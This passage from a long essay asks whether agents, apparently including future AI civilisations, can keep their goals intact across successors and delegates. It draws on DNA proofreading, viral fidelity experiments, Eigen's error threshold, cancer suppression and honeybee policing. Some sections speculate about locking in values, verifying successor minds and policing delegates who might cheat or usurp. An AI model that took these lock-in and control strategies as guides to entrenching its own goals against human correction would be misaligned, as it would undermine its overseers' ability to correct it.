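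These figures assume that failures are independent and that a working civilisation keeps replacing worn-out hardware. A computer virus that reached every site, or a fault in the program that counts the votes, could corrupt all 25 copies at once.

The reader then asked whether using 24 of every 25 units of storage for redundancy would put a civilisation at a disadvantage. The reply was that this depends on how much data it protects this way. Protecting every bit would be a heavy burden, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take relatively little storage. A petabyte protected this way would fit on 1,000 hard drives of 25 terabytes each.

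That amount of storage stays the same however large the civilisation becomes. If its resources double in each generation, the fraction it uses to store the file halves each time, as in the third row of the table. The civilisation uses resources on the file in every generation, but the total effect on its share is as limited as that of a one-time use of resources.

Rivals that tolerate drift may need much of this protection too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that random errors might split a civilisation into squabbling factions rather than slowly change its values, and a unified enemy could easily conquer those factions. If so, both kinds of agent have reason to prevent errors, and doing so puts neither at a disadvantage.

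### Why might the cost return?

An agent can use error correction to preserve a goal stored in a separate file. If its goals are spread through its whole mind, as they may be in a neural network, it would have to store and restart complete copies of that mind instead. Those copies would have its old abilities as well as its old goals, so the agent would have to check a better design before it could benefit from it.

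A goal that survives intact doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation that has permanently adopted the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design of "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) would be twice as efficient. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is common throughout the civilisation, and the design produces something else. The civilisation could rebuild everything around this mistake while every bit of its goal file remained correct.

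The civilisation could try to prevent this by locking in the original design instead. But that design might also be flawed, and another bad argument could mislead the civilisation about how to reproduce it.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that a civilisation could protect itself by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything that looked like philosophy. They consider this a bad idea. The reader objects that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so banning philosophy would hold back technology too. The reader also thinks feasibility is the wrong test, because a method that lost 99% of the universe's potential value would be feasible but hardly worth using.

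Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic about civilisations that keep thinking. Such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. They expect a competent civilisation would probably reach the right answers, where they exist. But it would have to run these checks for each important new argument, while a rival that didn't care about the result could act at once.

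Greater wealth would pay for more reviewers, but it might not make reviews any faster. If each new design raises an agent's growth rate by one percentage point a month, and a review delays each design by a month, the agent loses about 1% per design. If growth rates have a limit, so does the total loss. For example, if the designs raise growth from 1% to 11% a month, the total loss is about 10%, however many steps that takes. This assumes that the agent works on the next design while it reviews the current one. If each review also holds up all the later designs, the delays add up and the agent falls much further behind.

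Distance can also prevent founders from checking on their successors. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth now can only ever reach places that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. A ship that goes more than half that distance can never return or send a message home. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond this point. The founders could never find out whether a colony there had kept their goals, and they could not reset it if it hadn't. Ord warns that a civilisation on this scale might fail to achieve its original aims because its values had drifted too far.

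The founders could send the same tested mind to every colony and give each colony its own set of error-corrected copies. One check would then cover billions of galaxies. A colony would need a new check only when it wanted to redesign itself, perhaps to keep up with a neighbour. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that competition will become a problem again each time civilisations from different planets meet.

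Redesigns may eventually stop being useful, which would remove most of the recurring cost. *AGI and Lock-in* lists technological maturity, when no disruptive inventions remain to be made, among the conditions that could make values stable without much deliberate effort. However, Assadi notes that rapid technological change currently prevents selection from having its full effect, because conditions change before the best-adapted institutions can take over. In a mature civilisation, any small remaining disadvantage would have much longer to accumulate. A constant disadvantage of one part in a million per generation would halve a line's resources relative to its rival's in about 700,000 generations.

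The cost of preserving goals probably depends more on how many times a system is redesigned than on how much time passes. The cost seems negligible for exact copying, but each radical redesign could require a new investigation.

### What does waiting cost on a cosmic scale?

A century of tests would be a very long wait for a company or a government, but a short one for a civilisation that could last billions of years. Ord estimates that the region a civilisation could reach from Earth shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or about three of its 20 billion galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilisation could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

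Ord concludes that there is no real need to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the ships, the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy by just one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a century spent testing a successor would lose about one part in 50 million. For an agent already 90% sure that its successor shared its goals, the tests would be worth the wait if they raised that figure by more than two millionths of a percentage point.

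The estimates rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and assume that galaxies are lost only through this expansion. They are proportionally almost the same for ships at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

### When can a short delay decide everything?

A delay can lose far more galaxies to a rival than to the expansion of space. Suppose A and B leave from the same planet in equally fast ships, and whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it. If B leaves on the first day and A spends a year testing its successor, B reaches every galaxy first. Because of the delay, A loses three galaxies to the expansion of space and the other 20 billion to B.

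This depends on B being able to hold what it reaches, which requires defenders to have some advantage. It also depends on A and B starting from the same place. If they start a million light years apart and travel at nearly the speed of light, delaying A by a year moves the point where they meet by only half a light year, so A loses almost nothing.

Even if both start from the same place, A could recover if it used the year to build faster ships. If its ships were 0.1% faster than B's, they would overtake B's after about 1,000 years. If B travelled at close to the speed of light, that would happen only about 1,000 light years from home, and A would reach every other galaxy first. But this works only if B can't build and send faster ships too. A also can't catch up once both are travelling as fast as physics allows.

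A might also avoid the delay by launching simple ships on the first day, finishing the tests of its successor at home, and then transmitting the successor to the ships by radio. A message sent one year after a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would catch up with it 100 years after launch, when the ship was 99 light years away. For any destination farther than that, the year of testing would not delay the successor's arrival. The ships would need to be able to receive and run the successor, and to verify that the message came from A, since B would have a strong reason to send a forged one.

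## What does accurate copying cost living things?

Biologists have measured some of what living things give up to copy their genes accurately. Genes aren't final values, but they show how much a line of descent gives up in every generation to pass something on unchanged, and how it fares against rivals that give up less.

### How do cells copy DNA so accurately?

A strand of DNA is a sequence of four chemical bases, and a cell copies it by matching each base with its partner. Wrong partners also bind, though less firmly. From the difference in binding energy, Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, estimate that base pairing alone would put the wrong base in one place in every 10 to 100. Cells make only about one error in every 100 million to 10 billion bases. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*,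 describe three stages that account for the difference:

- Selection. The polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new strand, closes around each incoming base. A wrong pair doesn't fit this pocket, so the reaction that attaches it runs slowly. About one error per 10,000 to 100,000 bases gets through.
- Proofreading. After the polymerase attaches a wrong base, the end of the new strand tends to peel away from the template and move to another part of the enzyme, which cuts the base off. This makes copying another 100 to 1,000 times more accurate, leaving one error per 1 million to 100 million bases.
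- Mismatch repair. Other proteins find mismatched pairs in the new DNA, remove the stretch around the error and fill the gap, which brings the error rate down to its final level.

A human cell copies about 12.8 billion bases each time it divides. According to *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, the selection of bases by DNA polymerase would alone leave about 120,000 errors. Proofreading reduces these to about 1,300, and mismatch repair then reduces them to roughly one.

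Because the stages work one after another, their effects multiply. A cell in which one stage fails mutates 10 to 100 times as often, according to *DNA Polymerases at the Eukaryotic Replication Fork Thirty Years after*. A goal-preserving agent could combine imperfect tests in the same way. Three tests that each catch 99% of bad successors would together miss one in a million if they fail independently. If all three tended to miss the same successors, they might together miss almost as many as one test does.

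### How does kinetic proofreading work?

A piece that binds less firmly falls off sooner, so an enzyme can separate wrong pieces from right ones by waiting before it attaches them. Without a supply of energy, this method has a limit. If a wrong piece binds with an energy Δ*E* lower than a right one, the ratio of wrong to right pieces at equilibrium is

*f* = *e*^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. John Hopfield in 1974 and Jacques Ninio in 1975 independently explained how cells get below this limit, through a mechanism now known as kinetic proofreading:

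1. A piece binds to the enzyme. Most wrong pieces fall off quickly.
2. If the piece is still there after a while, the enzyme takes an irreversible step, using the energy of a molecule such as GTP.
3. The piece can now fall off again before the enzyme attaches it for good, and wrong pieces again leave sooner.

Each wait can reduce the ratio of wrong to right pieces by a factor of *f*, so two waits can reduce it to *f*². If *f* is 1 in 100, *f*² is 1 in 10,000. The step between the waits has to be irreversible. Otherwise pieces could skip the first check by entering the second stage through the exit meant for wrong pieces, and the ratio would return to *f*.

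An enzyme can get close to *f*² only by discarding nearly all the right pieces as well. Suppose that right and wrong pieces are equally common, and that wrong ones fall off 100 times as fast. The longer the enzyme waits at each check, the fewer right pieces are still there at the end:

| Right pieces that pass each check | Ratio of wrong to right after one check | After two checks | Energy-consuming steps per right piece kept |
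|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,550 | 2 |
| 9% | 1 in 91 | 1 in 8,300 | 11 |

In the last row, fewer than 1% of correct pieces pass both checks, so the enzyme needs about 120 attempts for each one it keeps, and each attempt takes longer.

The ribosome, which builds proteins from amino acids, would add the wrong one more than 5% of the time if it relied on binding alone, according to *Many will enter, few will win*. At a 5% error rate, only about one in 5 million proteins of 300 amino acids would be free of errors. If the error rate were squared, to 0.25%, about 47% of them would be free of errors.

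DNA polymerase loses time in a similar way. *Switching between Exonucleolysis and Replication by T7 DNA Polymerase Ensures High Fidelity* used optical tweezers, which hold single molecules with light, and recorded frequent pauses and reversals as the enzyme switched between copying and correcting. The enzyme also removes some correct bases by mistake, and replacing them takes more energy and time.

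Waiting longer doesn't always reduce errors. In a model of how immune cells recognise foreign molecules, *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* found that errors rose sharply at very low speeds if some molecules could bypass the early checks. At those speeds, so few molecules get through by the proper route that even rare bypasses account for many of those that get through.

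### Do real enzymes favour speed or accuracy?

Banerjee, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2017), in *Elucidating interplay of speed and accuracy in biological error correction*, used measured reaction rates to compare the DNA polymerase of the virus T7 and the ribosome of the bacterium *E. coli* with the fastest and most accurate versions their model allowed. They concluded that natural selection has favoured speed as long as errors stay at a tolerable level. However, the enzymes run slightly below their maximum speed. In the model, making proteins a percent or two below maximum speed kept accuracy high and saved a lot of energy.

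How many errors a living thing can tolerate depends on how long they last. Cells make about one error in 10,000 when building proteins and one in a billion when copying DNA. A faulty protein does harm only until the cell replaces it, but descendants can inherit a faulty gene. An agent might likewise check a successor much more carefully than a delegate it could replace the next day.

Different copying machinery can also be both more accurate and faster. *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (2017) used the same measured rates and found that T7's DNA polymerase was about 100 times faster than the ribosome, made far fewer errors and dissipated energy about 100 times more slowly. Selection seems to have improved DNA copying in all three respects at once. Once an enzyme is this good, a trade-off may limit further improvement.

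### What happens when a virus copies more accurately?

Experiments with viruses can test whether accuracy slows copying, because a single mutation can change both accuracy and speed. Many viruses store their genes in RNA rather than DNA, and nearly all of these viruses lack proofreading. Their polymerases could still make fewer errors by taking longer before attaching each base, but this should slow the virus's replication.

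Furió, Moya and Sanjuán (2005), in *The cost of replication fidelity in an RNA virus*, tested whether more accurate copying slows growth in vesicular stomatitis virus. They made eight versions of the virus, each with one change in its polymerase, and measured how fast each grew in hamster cells. To measure mutation rates, they counted how many of 84 small cultures produced viruses resistant to an antibody. Versions that mutated less also grew more slowly, with a correlation of 0.88 between mutation rate and growth rate.

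The differences in mutation rate were small, and six of the eight changes had significantly weakened the virus, so the correlation is limited evidence. Furió and colleagues then grew three lines of each version through ten rounds of infection. All 24 lines became fitter, and their average mutation rate rose from 0.76 to 1.69 times that of the ordinary virus. They apparently regained speed by copying less accurately. Starting with a higher mutation rate did not make a line adapt faster. The slow, accurate versions improved most, probably because they had the most fitness to regain.

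But mutations also reduced the ordinary virus's average fitness, by 11% on Furió and colleagues' lower estimate. They calculated that the best balance between speed and accuracy would be about 0.16 mutations per copied genome. That figure is uncertain, and its range of 0.045 to 0.275 includes the 0.07 they measured.

Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, had a more accurate version of poliovirus compete with the ordinary virus in human cells. The accurate virus had a relative fitness of 0.78, where 1 means equal fitness. They estimated that mutations lowered the ordinary virus's fitness by 0.137 and the accurate one's by only 0.037. If these effects add together, the accurate virus gained 0.10 by making fewer errors but lost about 0.32 by copying more slowly.

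The researchers then selected for speed by collecting new viruses after only 4.5 hours and using them to infect fresh cells. In all five lines, the accurate virus changed back to the ordinary form within 15 rounds. In another experiment, they made it harder for the virus to change back, and it acquired other mutations that together increased its fitness and its mutation rate.

Another accurate polymerase attached only 4 bases a second, compared with 37 for the ordinary enzyme, but was about 4.5 times better at selecting the right base. Viruses with this polymerase soon acquired changes that made it faster and less accurate.

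### Was the accurate virus too slow, or too slow to adapt?

A virus that mutates less might also do badly because it produces fewer useful mutations. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* (Pfeiffer and Kirkegaard, 2005) describes an experiment in which both the accurate and the ordinary poliovirus were given a defect that a single mutation could reverse. The accurate virus lost even when it started with ten times as many particles, which is consistent with it being too slow to produce that mutation.

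Fitzsimmons and colleagues reply that such tests mainly measure how often a useful mutation appears and leave out most of the harm mutations do. In their own test, both viruses became about ten times fitter over 20 rounds in human cells, and the ordinary one improved only slightly faster. In mouse cells, the accurate virus improved faster.

Their experiments in mice also suggest that slower copying makes the accurate virus less dangerous. It took longer than the ordinary virus to cause paralysis. A mutation elsewhere in its genome sped up copying without apparently affecting accuracy, and made it almost as dangerous as the ordinary virus. Restoring the ordinary mutation rate, with little gain in fitness, made it only slightly more dangerous.

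This explanation may not hold for every virus. Kautz and Forrester (2018), in *RNA Virus Fidelity Mutants*, review more than 50 viruses with altered copying accuracy and find that the changes typically weaken them in animals but not in cell culture. If slow copying were the only problem, the viruses should usually be weaker in both. But Fitzsimmons and colleagues detected their virus's slower growth in a single round of infection only by synchronising infections carefully and measuring often, so less sensitive experiments could have missed it.

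A line can also protect itself by making errors less harmful. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. The one that copied faster won under ordinary conditions, but the slower one won when chemicals raised the mutation rate, because mutations did it less damage. By analogy, an agent that can't copy its goal exactly might choose a goal for which small changes do little harm. A successor with slightly different taste in books would still serve the goal of a thriving library fairly well, but if the goal is to preserve one particular manuscript, a small change could mean the manuscript is lost.

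### Can proofreading make copying faster?

Errors can slow copying too. After a polymerase attaches a wrong base, it may take up to 1,000 times longer to attach the next one, because the end of the strand is out of position. Kabir Husain, who led the 2024 study with Riccardo Ravasio, compares this to putting the wrong piece in a jigsaw puzzle, which makes the next piece hard to place (UChicago News, *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*).

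Ravasio and Husain's team calculate the time needed to copy a strand of *L* bases as roughly

*Lt* + *Lμτ*

where *t* is the time per base without stalls, *μ* is the error rate and *τ* is the length of a stall. Suppose that a base takes one millisecond, a stall takes one second, and one base in 100 is wrong. Copying then takes an average of 11 milliseconds per base. If proofreading doubles the basic time but reduces errors to one in 10,000, the average falls to 2.1 milliseconds. But if only one base in 100,000 was wrong to begin with, the average was already 1.01 milliseconds, and the same proofreading would nearly double it.

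The researchers simulated the evolution of a polymerase, selecting only for speed. Copying became faster, as expected, but errors also fell, and the enzyme used more energy. They then examined measurements of 213 variants of a yeast polymerase. The variants that made fewer errors also tended to be faster, across a ten-thousandfold range of error rates. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of speed, because the data record how many copies of a piece of DNA each variant maintained, which also depends on how long the enzyme stays attached.

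Ravasio and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found a trade-off partly because they compared only a few variants of enzymes that were already highly adapted. The poliovirus results show how such comparisons can mislead. The ordinary polymerase was both faster and more accurate than a partly recovered one. Comparing the recovered polymerase only with its slow parent would suggest a trade-off, because it was faster but less accurate than that parent.

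A cell can copy faster by abandoning slow attempts, even if it can't recognise errors. Suppose a copying attempt takes one hour nine times out of ten and 100 hours the rest of the time, for an average of 10.9 hours. If the cell abandons every attempt that hasn't finished after an hour and starts again, the average time to complete a copy falls to 1.1 hours. If errors cause the delays, the finished copies will also contain fewer errors.

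*When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (2026) derives conditions for this effect. If stalls are long and vary enough in length, a little proofreading improves both speed and accuracy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only near the limits of what a system can do, but that real proofreading systems have evolved quite close to those limits. Early, sloppy copiers may therefore have been able to become more accurate without slowing down or using more energy, and perhaps even while copying faster, whereas their highly adapted descendants may need to copy much more slowly or use much more energy to do so.

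### How long a sequence can survive copying errors?

Copying errors also limit how much information a line can keep. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this limit, now called the error threshold, depends on the error rate and on the strength of selection. Suppose that the best sequence has *L* bases, leaves *s* times as many copies as its mutants, and has a probability *u* of an error at each base. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, or about *e*^(−*uL*). The best sequence lasts only if *s* times this probability is greater than 1, so its length must be less than about

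*L* = ln(*s*)/*u*

Flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, typically make about one error per 10,000 bases copied, according to *The Role of the Flavivirus Replicase in Viral Diversity and Adaptation*. If the best sequence leaves ten times as many copies as its mutants, the longest genome that selection can maintain is ln(10)/0.0001, or about 23,000 bases, roughly twice the actual length of about 11,000. If it left only twice as many, the limit would be about 6,900 bases, too short for the actual genome.

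Accuracy affects this limit much more than selective advantage does. Making copying ten times more accurate raises the limit tenfold, while increasing the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles it. If early life had relied on base pairing with an error rate of 1 in 100, the same tenfold advantage would have sustained only 230 bases, enough to encode a protein of about 76 amino acids. That is probably too few for an enzyme that could copy more accurately. Selection for speed alone might have helped early life get past this limit, since it could have favoured error correction before any long sequence needed it.

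Many organisms copy their genomes far more accurately than the threshold requires. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports that microbes with DNA genomes typically acquire 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per copied genome, or about one mutation in every 300 copies. Mutations can do harm long before enough accumulate to destroy the whole sequence, so natural selection can favour greater accuracy until preventing another error would burden the organism more than the error would harm it.

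### Do the same costs apply to copying values?

An agent that copies its values also has to weigh what it gives up for accuracy against the harm errors do. But a harmful mutation usually hurts the organism itself and its line. Most mutations that have any effect damage something that worked, so the organism grows more slowly or leaves fewer descendants. If one copy in 100 carries a fatal error, a line that gives up half a percent of its growth to prevent those errors will outgrow one that doesn't.

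An agent's final values may change without making it less competent. An agent that used to want libraries and now wants racecourses could still plan, build and gather resources just as well. If one successor in 100 changes in this way, the founder loses 1% by its own standards, but its line grows just as fast. Any resources used to prevent the change will then slow the line's growth. So although selection for growth favours accurate copying of genes, it doesn't necessarily favour accurate copying of values.

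In Eigen's formula, if successors with the original value grow no faster than those with a changed one, *s* is 1 and ln(*s*) is 0, so selection can't maintain even the simplest value. The value lasts only as long as each agent happens to copy it correctly. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and no changes back, half of all lines would lose it within about 6,900 generations. Natural selection removes many harmful mutations without anyone looking for them, but a goal-preserving agent has to find changed values itself.

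Selection for speed can't solve this problem either. It favours proofreading in polymerases because wrong bases cause stalls, but a successor with different values need not be slower. Abandoning slow successors would remove those that had become incompetent but keep fast ones regardless of their values.

Selection would still work against some changes in values, as it does against harmful mutations. A successor that lost interest in gathering resources or started fighting its siblings would probably be less successful. Exact duplication preserves both an agent's goals and its skills, but a redesign can keep or improve the skills while the goals change.

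A cancer cell may be the closest biological parallel to a competent successor with different goals, because it still grows and divides well but no longer in ways that benefit the body.

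## What do bodies and insect colonies gain by suppressing cheaters?

A body can't survive if its cells multiply freely, and a bee colony raises less brood if many of its workers lay eggs instead of working. Both gain a great deal by keeping their members at work for the group. An agent might gain similarly by preserving its goals, because delegates who share those goals have less reason to steal from it or fight one another. If the gain were large enough, agents that tolerate goal drift would lose their advantage.

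Drift-tolerant agents face the same problem with their delegates. A dynast may not mind what the heirs want, but the generals and tax collectors have to work for the family now, and a general who wants the throne is already a threat. The dynast has to find delegates who share the family's aims or closely watch those who don't.

Suppose agent A spends 3% of its income making sure that its delegates share its goals, and loses nothing to theft. Agent B, a dynast, hires anyone competent, spends 2% on auditors and loses another 2% to thefts the auditors miss. A keeps 97% of its income and B keeps 96%, so A grows faster if they are otherwise alike. If better auditors reduced the thefts to 0.5% for the same 2%, B would keep 97.5% and grow faster than A.

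Biologists call a member of a cooperating group a cheater if it reproduces or consumes at the group's expense. Policing is any action within the group that detects cheaters or cancels their gains. Neither word implies that a cell or a bee intends anything.

### How do bodies limit cheating?

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, classify the ways that cancer cells cheat by the five kinds of cooperation that a body needs from its cells:

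| What cooperating cells do | What cheating cells do |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Divide without control |
| Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
| Specialise in a particular job | Fail to specialise, and form disorganised masses |
| Share food and oxygen | Take more than their share, for example by making new blood vessels grow towards them |
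| Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade other tissue |

Failure to specialise appears in every form of multicellular life that Aktipis and colleagues reviewed, including plants and fungi.

Two features of animals keep most cheating by their cells from succeeding over generations. Nearly all animals can grow from a single fertilised egg, so an animal's cells start with the same genes. A liver cell also has no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm carry its genes.

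Starting from one cell also stops cheaters from building up. Suppose an animal grew from a clump of 100 of its parent's cells, and ten of them had a mutation that made them divide too fast. These cheaters would start as 10% of the new body and would probably make up a larger share of the clump that started the next one. In a body that grows from one cell, an inherited mutation is in every cell or in none. If every cell has it, there are no cooperating cells to exploit, and the whole body does badly.

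Many animals, including mammals, also set aside the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in the embryo's development. A cheating mutation that arises later in the skin or liver can't reach the animal's offspring, however many copies of itself it makes. Rare cancers do spread directly between bodies, like the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. An agent could do something similar to setting aside a germ line by keeping one tested copy of itself out of use and making all its delegates from that copy.

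New cheaters still arise by mutation during an animal's life, though DNA repair keeps their number down. According to Aktipis and colleagues, animals have several overlapping checks on cell division, which can permanently stop a cell that starts to multiply or make it kill itself. The immune system also finds and destroys many abnormal cells. This defence is imperfect because tumours often benefit from the inflammation that an immune response causes.

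These defences respond to what a cell does, such as dividing at the wrong time, or to signs of damage, so none of them has to identify anything like a goal.

### Can a body police its cells too much?

The protein p53 controls much of this policing. When a cell's DNA is damaged, p53 can stop the cell from dividing or make it kill itself. In 2002, Tyner and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* explains that the mutant protein lacked the part that normally lets the cell break it down, so it kept activating the normal p53 as well.

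More than 45% of the ordinary mice developed tumours, while the mutants were highly resistant, according to *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism*. But the mutants lived only 96 weeks on average, 19% less than the ordinary mice's 118 weeks, apparently because their tissues could not replace lost cells well enough. Their bones thinned, their organs shrank, and one of their thigh muscles weighed less than half as much as normal.

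The mutants' p53 was active even when nothing was wrong. Researchers also bred "super-p53" mice, which had extra p53 under normal control, and these did not age early. *Metabolic Regulation by p53 Family Members* reports that they lived longer than usual if they also had an extra copy of a gene that helps activate p53. So most of the harm seems to come from policing healthy cells, and a body that targets its policing well can do more of it with little harm.

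Elephants may suppress cancer strongly without aging early as a result. Large, long-lived animals have more cells that could become cancerous and more time for it to happen, yet elephants and whales get less cancer than their size and lifespan would suggest. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, the gene for p53, while humans have one, and elephant cells kill themselves more readily when their DNA is damaged. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and how much they contribute is uncertain. Elephants can still live for more than 60 years.

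### Why do honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs?

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested an explanation for why so few of these males exist. The explanation depends on relatedness, the chance that a male carries a given one of a worker's genes. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, a son of the queen. Her relatedness to a nephew, the son of another worker, is 0.375 if the queen mated with only one male. If the queen mated with ten, many workers are half-sisters, and the average falls to 0.15.

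A honeybee queen mates with 10 to 20 males. As a result, a worker passes on more of her genes if the colony raises her brothers than if it raises her nephews, though she would pass on the most by raising her own sons. Workers therefore gain by destroying one another's eggs. Ratnieks and Visscher found that workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid eggs. Only about one male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

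Early experiments suggested that this policing was effective but wasteful. Workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs, but also about 50% of the queen's. However, the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* measured the losses among eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells for raising males and 4.1% from the cells for raising workers. The queen replaced 85% and 61% of these, respectively, within three days, so only about 1.5% of the cells of either type lost an egg and had no replacement by then. These figures leave out the time workers spend inspecting eggs, but they suggest that mistaken removals do little harm when the queen can easily replace the lost eggs.

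Relatedness is not the only reason for policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* emphasises that a colony may also benefit from stopping workers from laying eggs, because those that lay do less work. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers in one ant species police eggs only once the colony is large, although their relatedness never changes. Workers in small colonies don't seem to lay eggs, so policing would achieve little.

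### How much does policing add to shared interest?

Workers would help the colony to some extent even without policing, because they are related to the young it raises. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, estimate how far this would go. If all the workers laid eggs, nobody would feed the young and the colony would die. As more workers lay, each new layer does more harm to the colony and has less chance of raising sons of her own. In a large colony without policing, the fraction of workers that lay eggs should settle at

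(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the relatedness between workers. This is 14% if the queen mated once (*r* = 0.75) and 54% if she mated with ten males (*r* = 0.3).

Colonies that have lost their queen provide a test, because their workers stop policing and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. About 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs in these colonies, fairly close to the predicted 54%, compared with only 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. Shared interest therefore seems to keep a little over half of the workers from laying, and policing appears to deter most of the rest. These shares are rough, because a dying colony differs from a healthy one in other ways.

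In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared honeybees and nine species of wasp, and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species that policed them more effectively. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related, as the theory predicts. But in colonies with a queen, the most closely related workers laid the most. Shared interest does restrain workers, but stricter policing can more than make up for low relatedness.

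A colony's clearest gain comes from controlling which larvae become queens. In theory, about half of female honeybee larvae would develop as queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because workers give most larvae too little food to become queens. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, workers have no such control because queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells on the same food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, although the colony needs only one or two a year. The extra queens are wasted, since they can't work or start colonies alone, and the workers kill them.

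Queenless honeybee colonies are also inefficient, since workers lay more eggs than they can raise and spend time fighting. Biologists have good evidence that policing reduces waste inside a colony. They have much less evidence on whether such coercion helps a species compete with other species, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers list as an open question.

### What happens when cheaters evade the police?

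Most workers in a well-policed colony don't try to lay eggs. *When Resistance Is Useless* calls this acquiescence. Over many generations, natural selection favours workers that don't waste effort on eggs others will destroy, so successful policing leaves fewer eggs to destroy. But the workers' interests still conflict, and selection also favours any trait that lets a worker avoid detection.

Several species have evolved ways to escape suppression. Some bumblebee workers kill the queen, who would otherwise destroy their eggs. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where nobody destroys their eggs. In some stingless bees that raise queens in larger cells, a few larvae in worker cells develop into miniature queens. In one species, these dwarfs make up 86% of the queens raised but head only 22% of the colonies.

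The most damaging case is the Cape honeybee of South Africa. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females almost genetically identical to their mother. After beekeepers moved Cape colonies north around 1990, the descendants of a single worker began invading the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. The host workers don't remove the invaders' eggs, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. The invaders forage little and multiply while the host workers die off. When the colony collapses, the invaders move to another.

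This lineage copies itself very faithfully and does well as long as there are new colonies to invade. The hosts' policing works well against their own workers but fails against a cheater that passes as the queen. An agent that trusted delegates on the basis of a password alone would have the same weakness.

### When is costly policing worthwhile?

If policing uses up resources, an individual that leaves it to others can do better than its neighbours. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, modelled how it could still spread. A slightly different version appears in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003), where an individual's fitness is

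*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

The symbols mean:

- *w* is the individual's fitness, or expected reproductive success.
- *a* is how much it invests in policing its neighbours, and *ā* is the average in its group.
- *z* is how hard it competes with its neighbours for resources, and *z̄* is the average in its group.
- *c* is the cost of policing, and *d* is the cost of competing.

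The first factor is the vigour the individual has left after policing and competing. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing makes the group divide a fraction *ā* of these resources equally, and individuals receive the rest in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the success of the whole group, which competition reduces unless policing prevents it.

Suppose that competing costs the individual nothing directly (*d* = 0) and nobody polices. Competition then settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness of an individual to its group, including itself. Everyone's fitness is *r*. Now suppose that one individual invests a small amount *ε* in policing. This costs it *crε*. Its relatives tend to carry the same trait, so the group's average investment rises by *rε*, and the group's success rises by *r*(1 − *r*)*ε*. The gain is greater than the cost if

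*r* < 1 − *c*

Policing therefore spreads most easily among individuals that are not closely related. If *c* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.25, fitness is 0.25 without policing, and full policing raises it to 0.9. But if *r* is 0.95, the members already restrain themselves enough to reach a fitness of 0.95, and full policing would reduce it to 0.9.

Cells in a body police one another even though they are nearly identical. Among trillions of cells, mutation keeps producing a few whose interests differ from the rest, and one of them can be enough to kill the body. The model treats relatedness as fixed, so it doesn't account for these mutations.

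Frank (1996) also found that small differences in resources can lead to large differences in how much individuals police. The strongest or richest members do most of the policing because they give up relatively little by doing so. An agent much more powerful than its delegates may therefore give up little by controlling them, whatever they want.

### Does an agent need delegates that share its goals?

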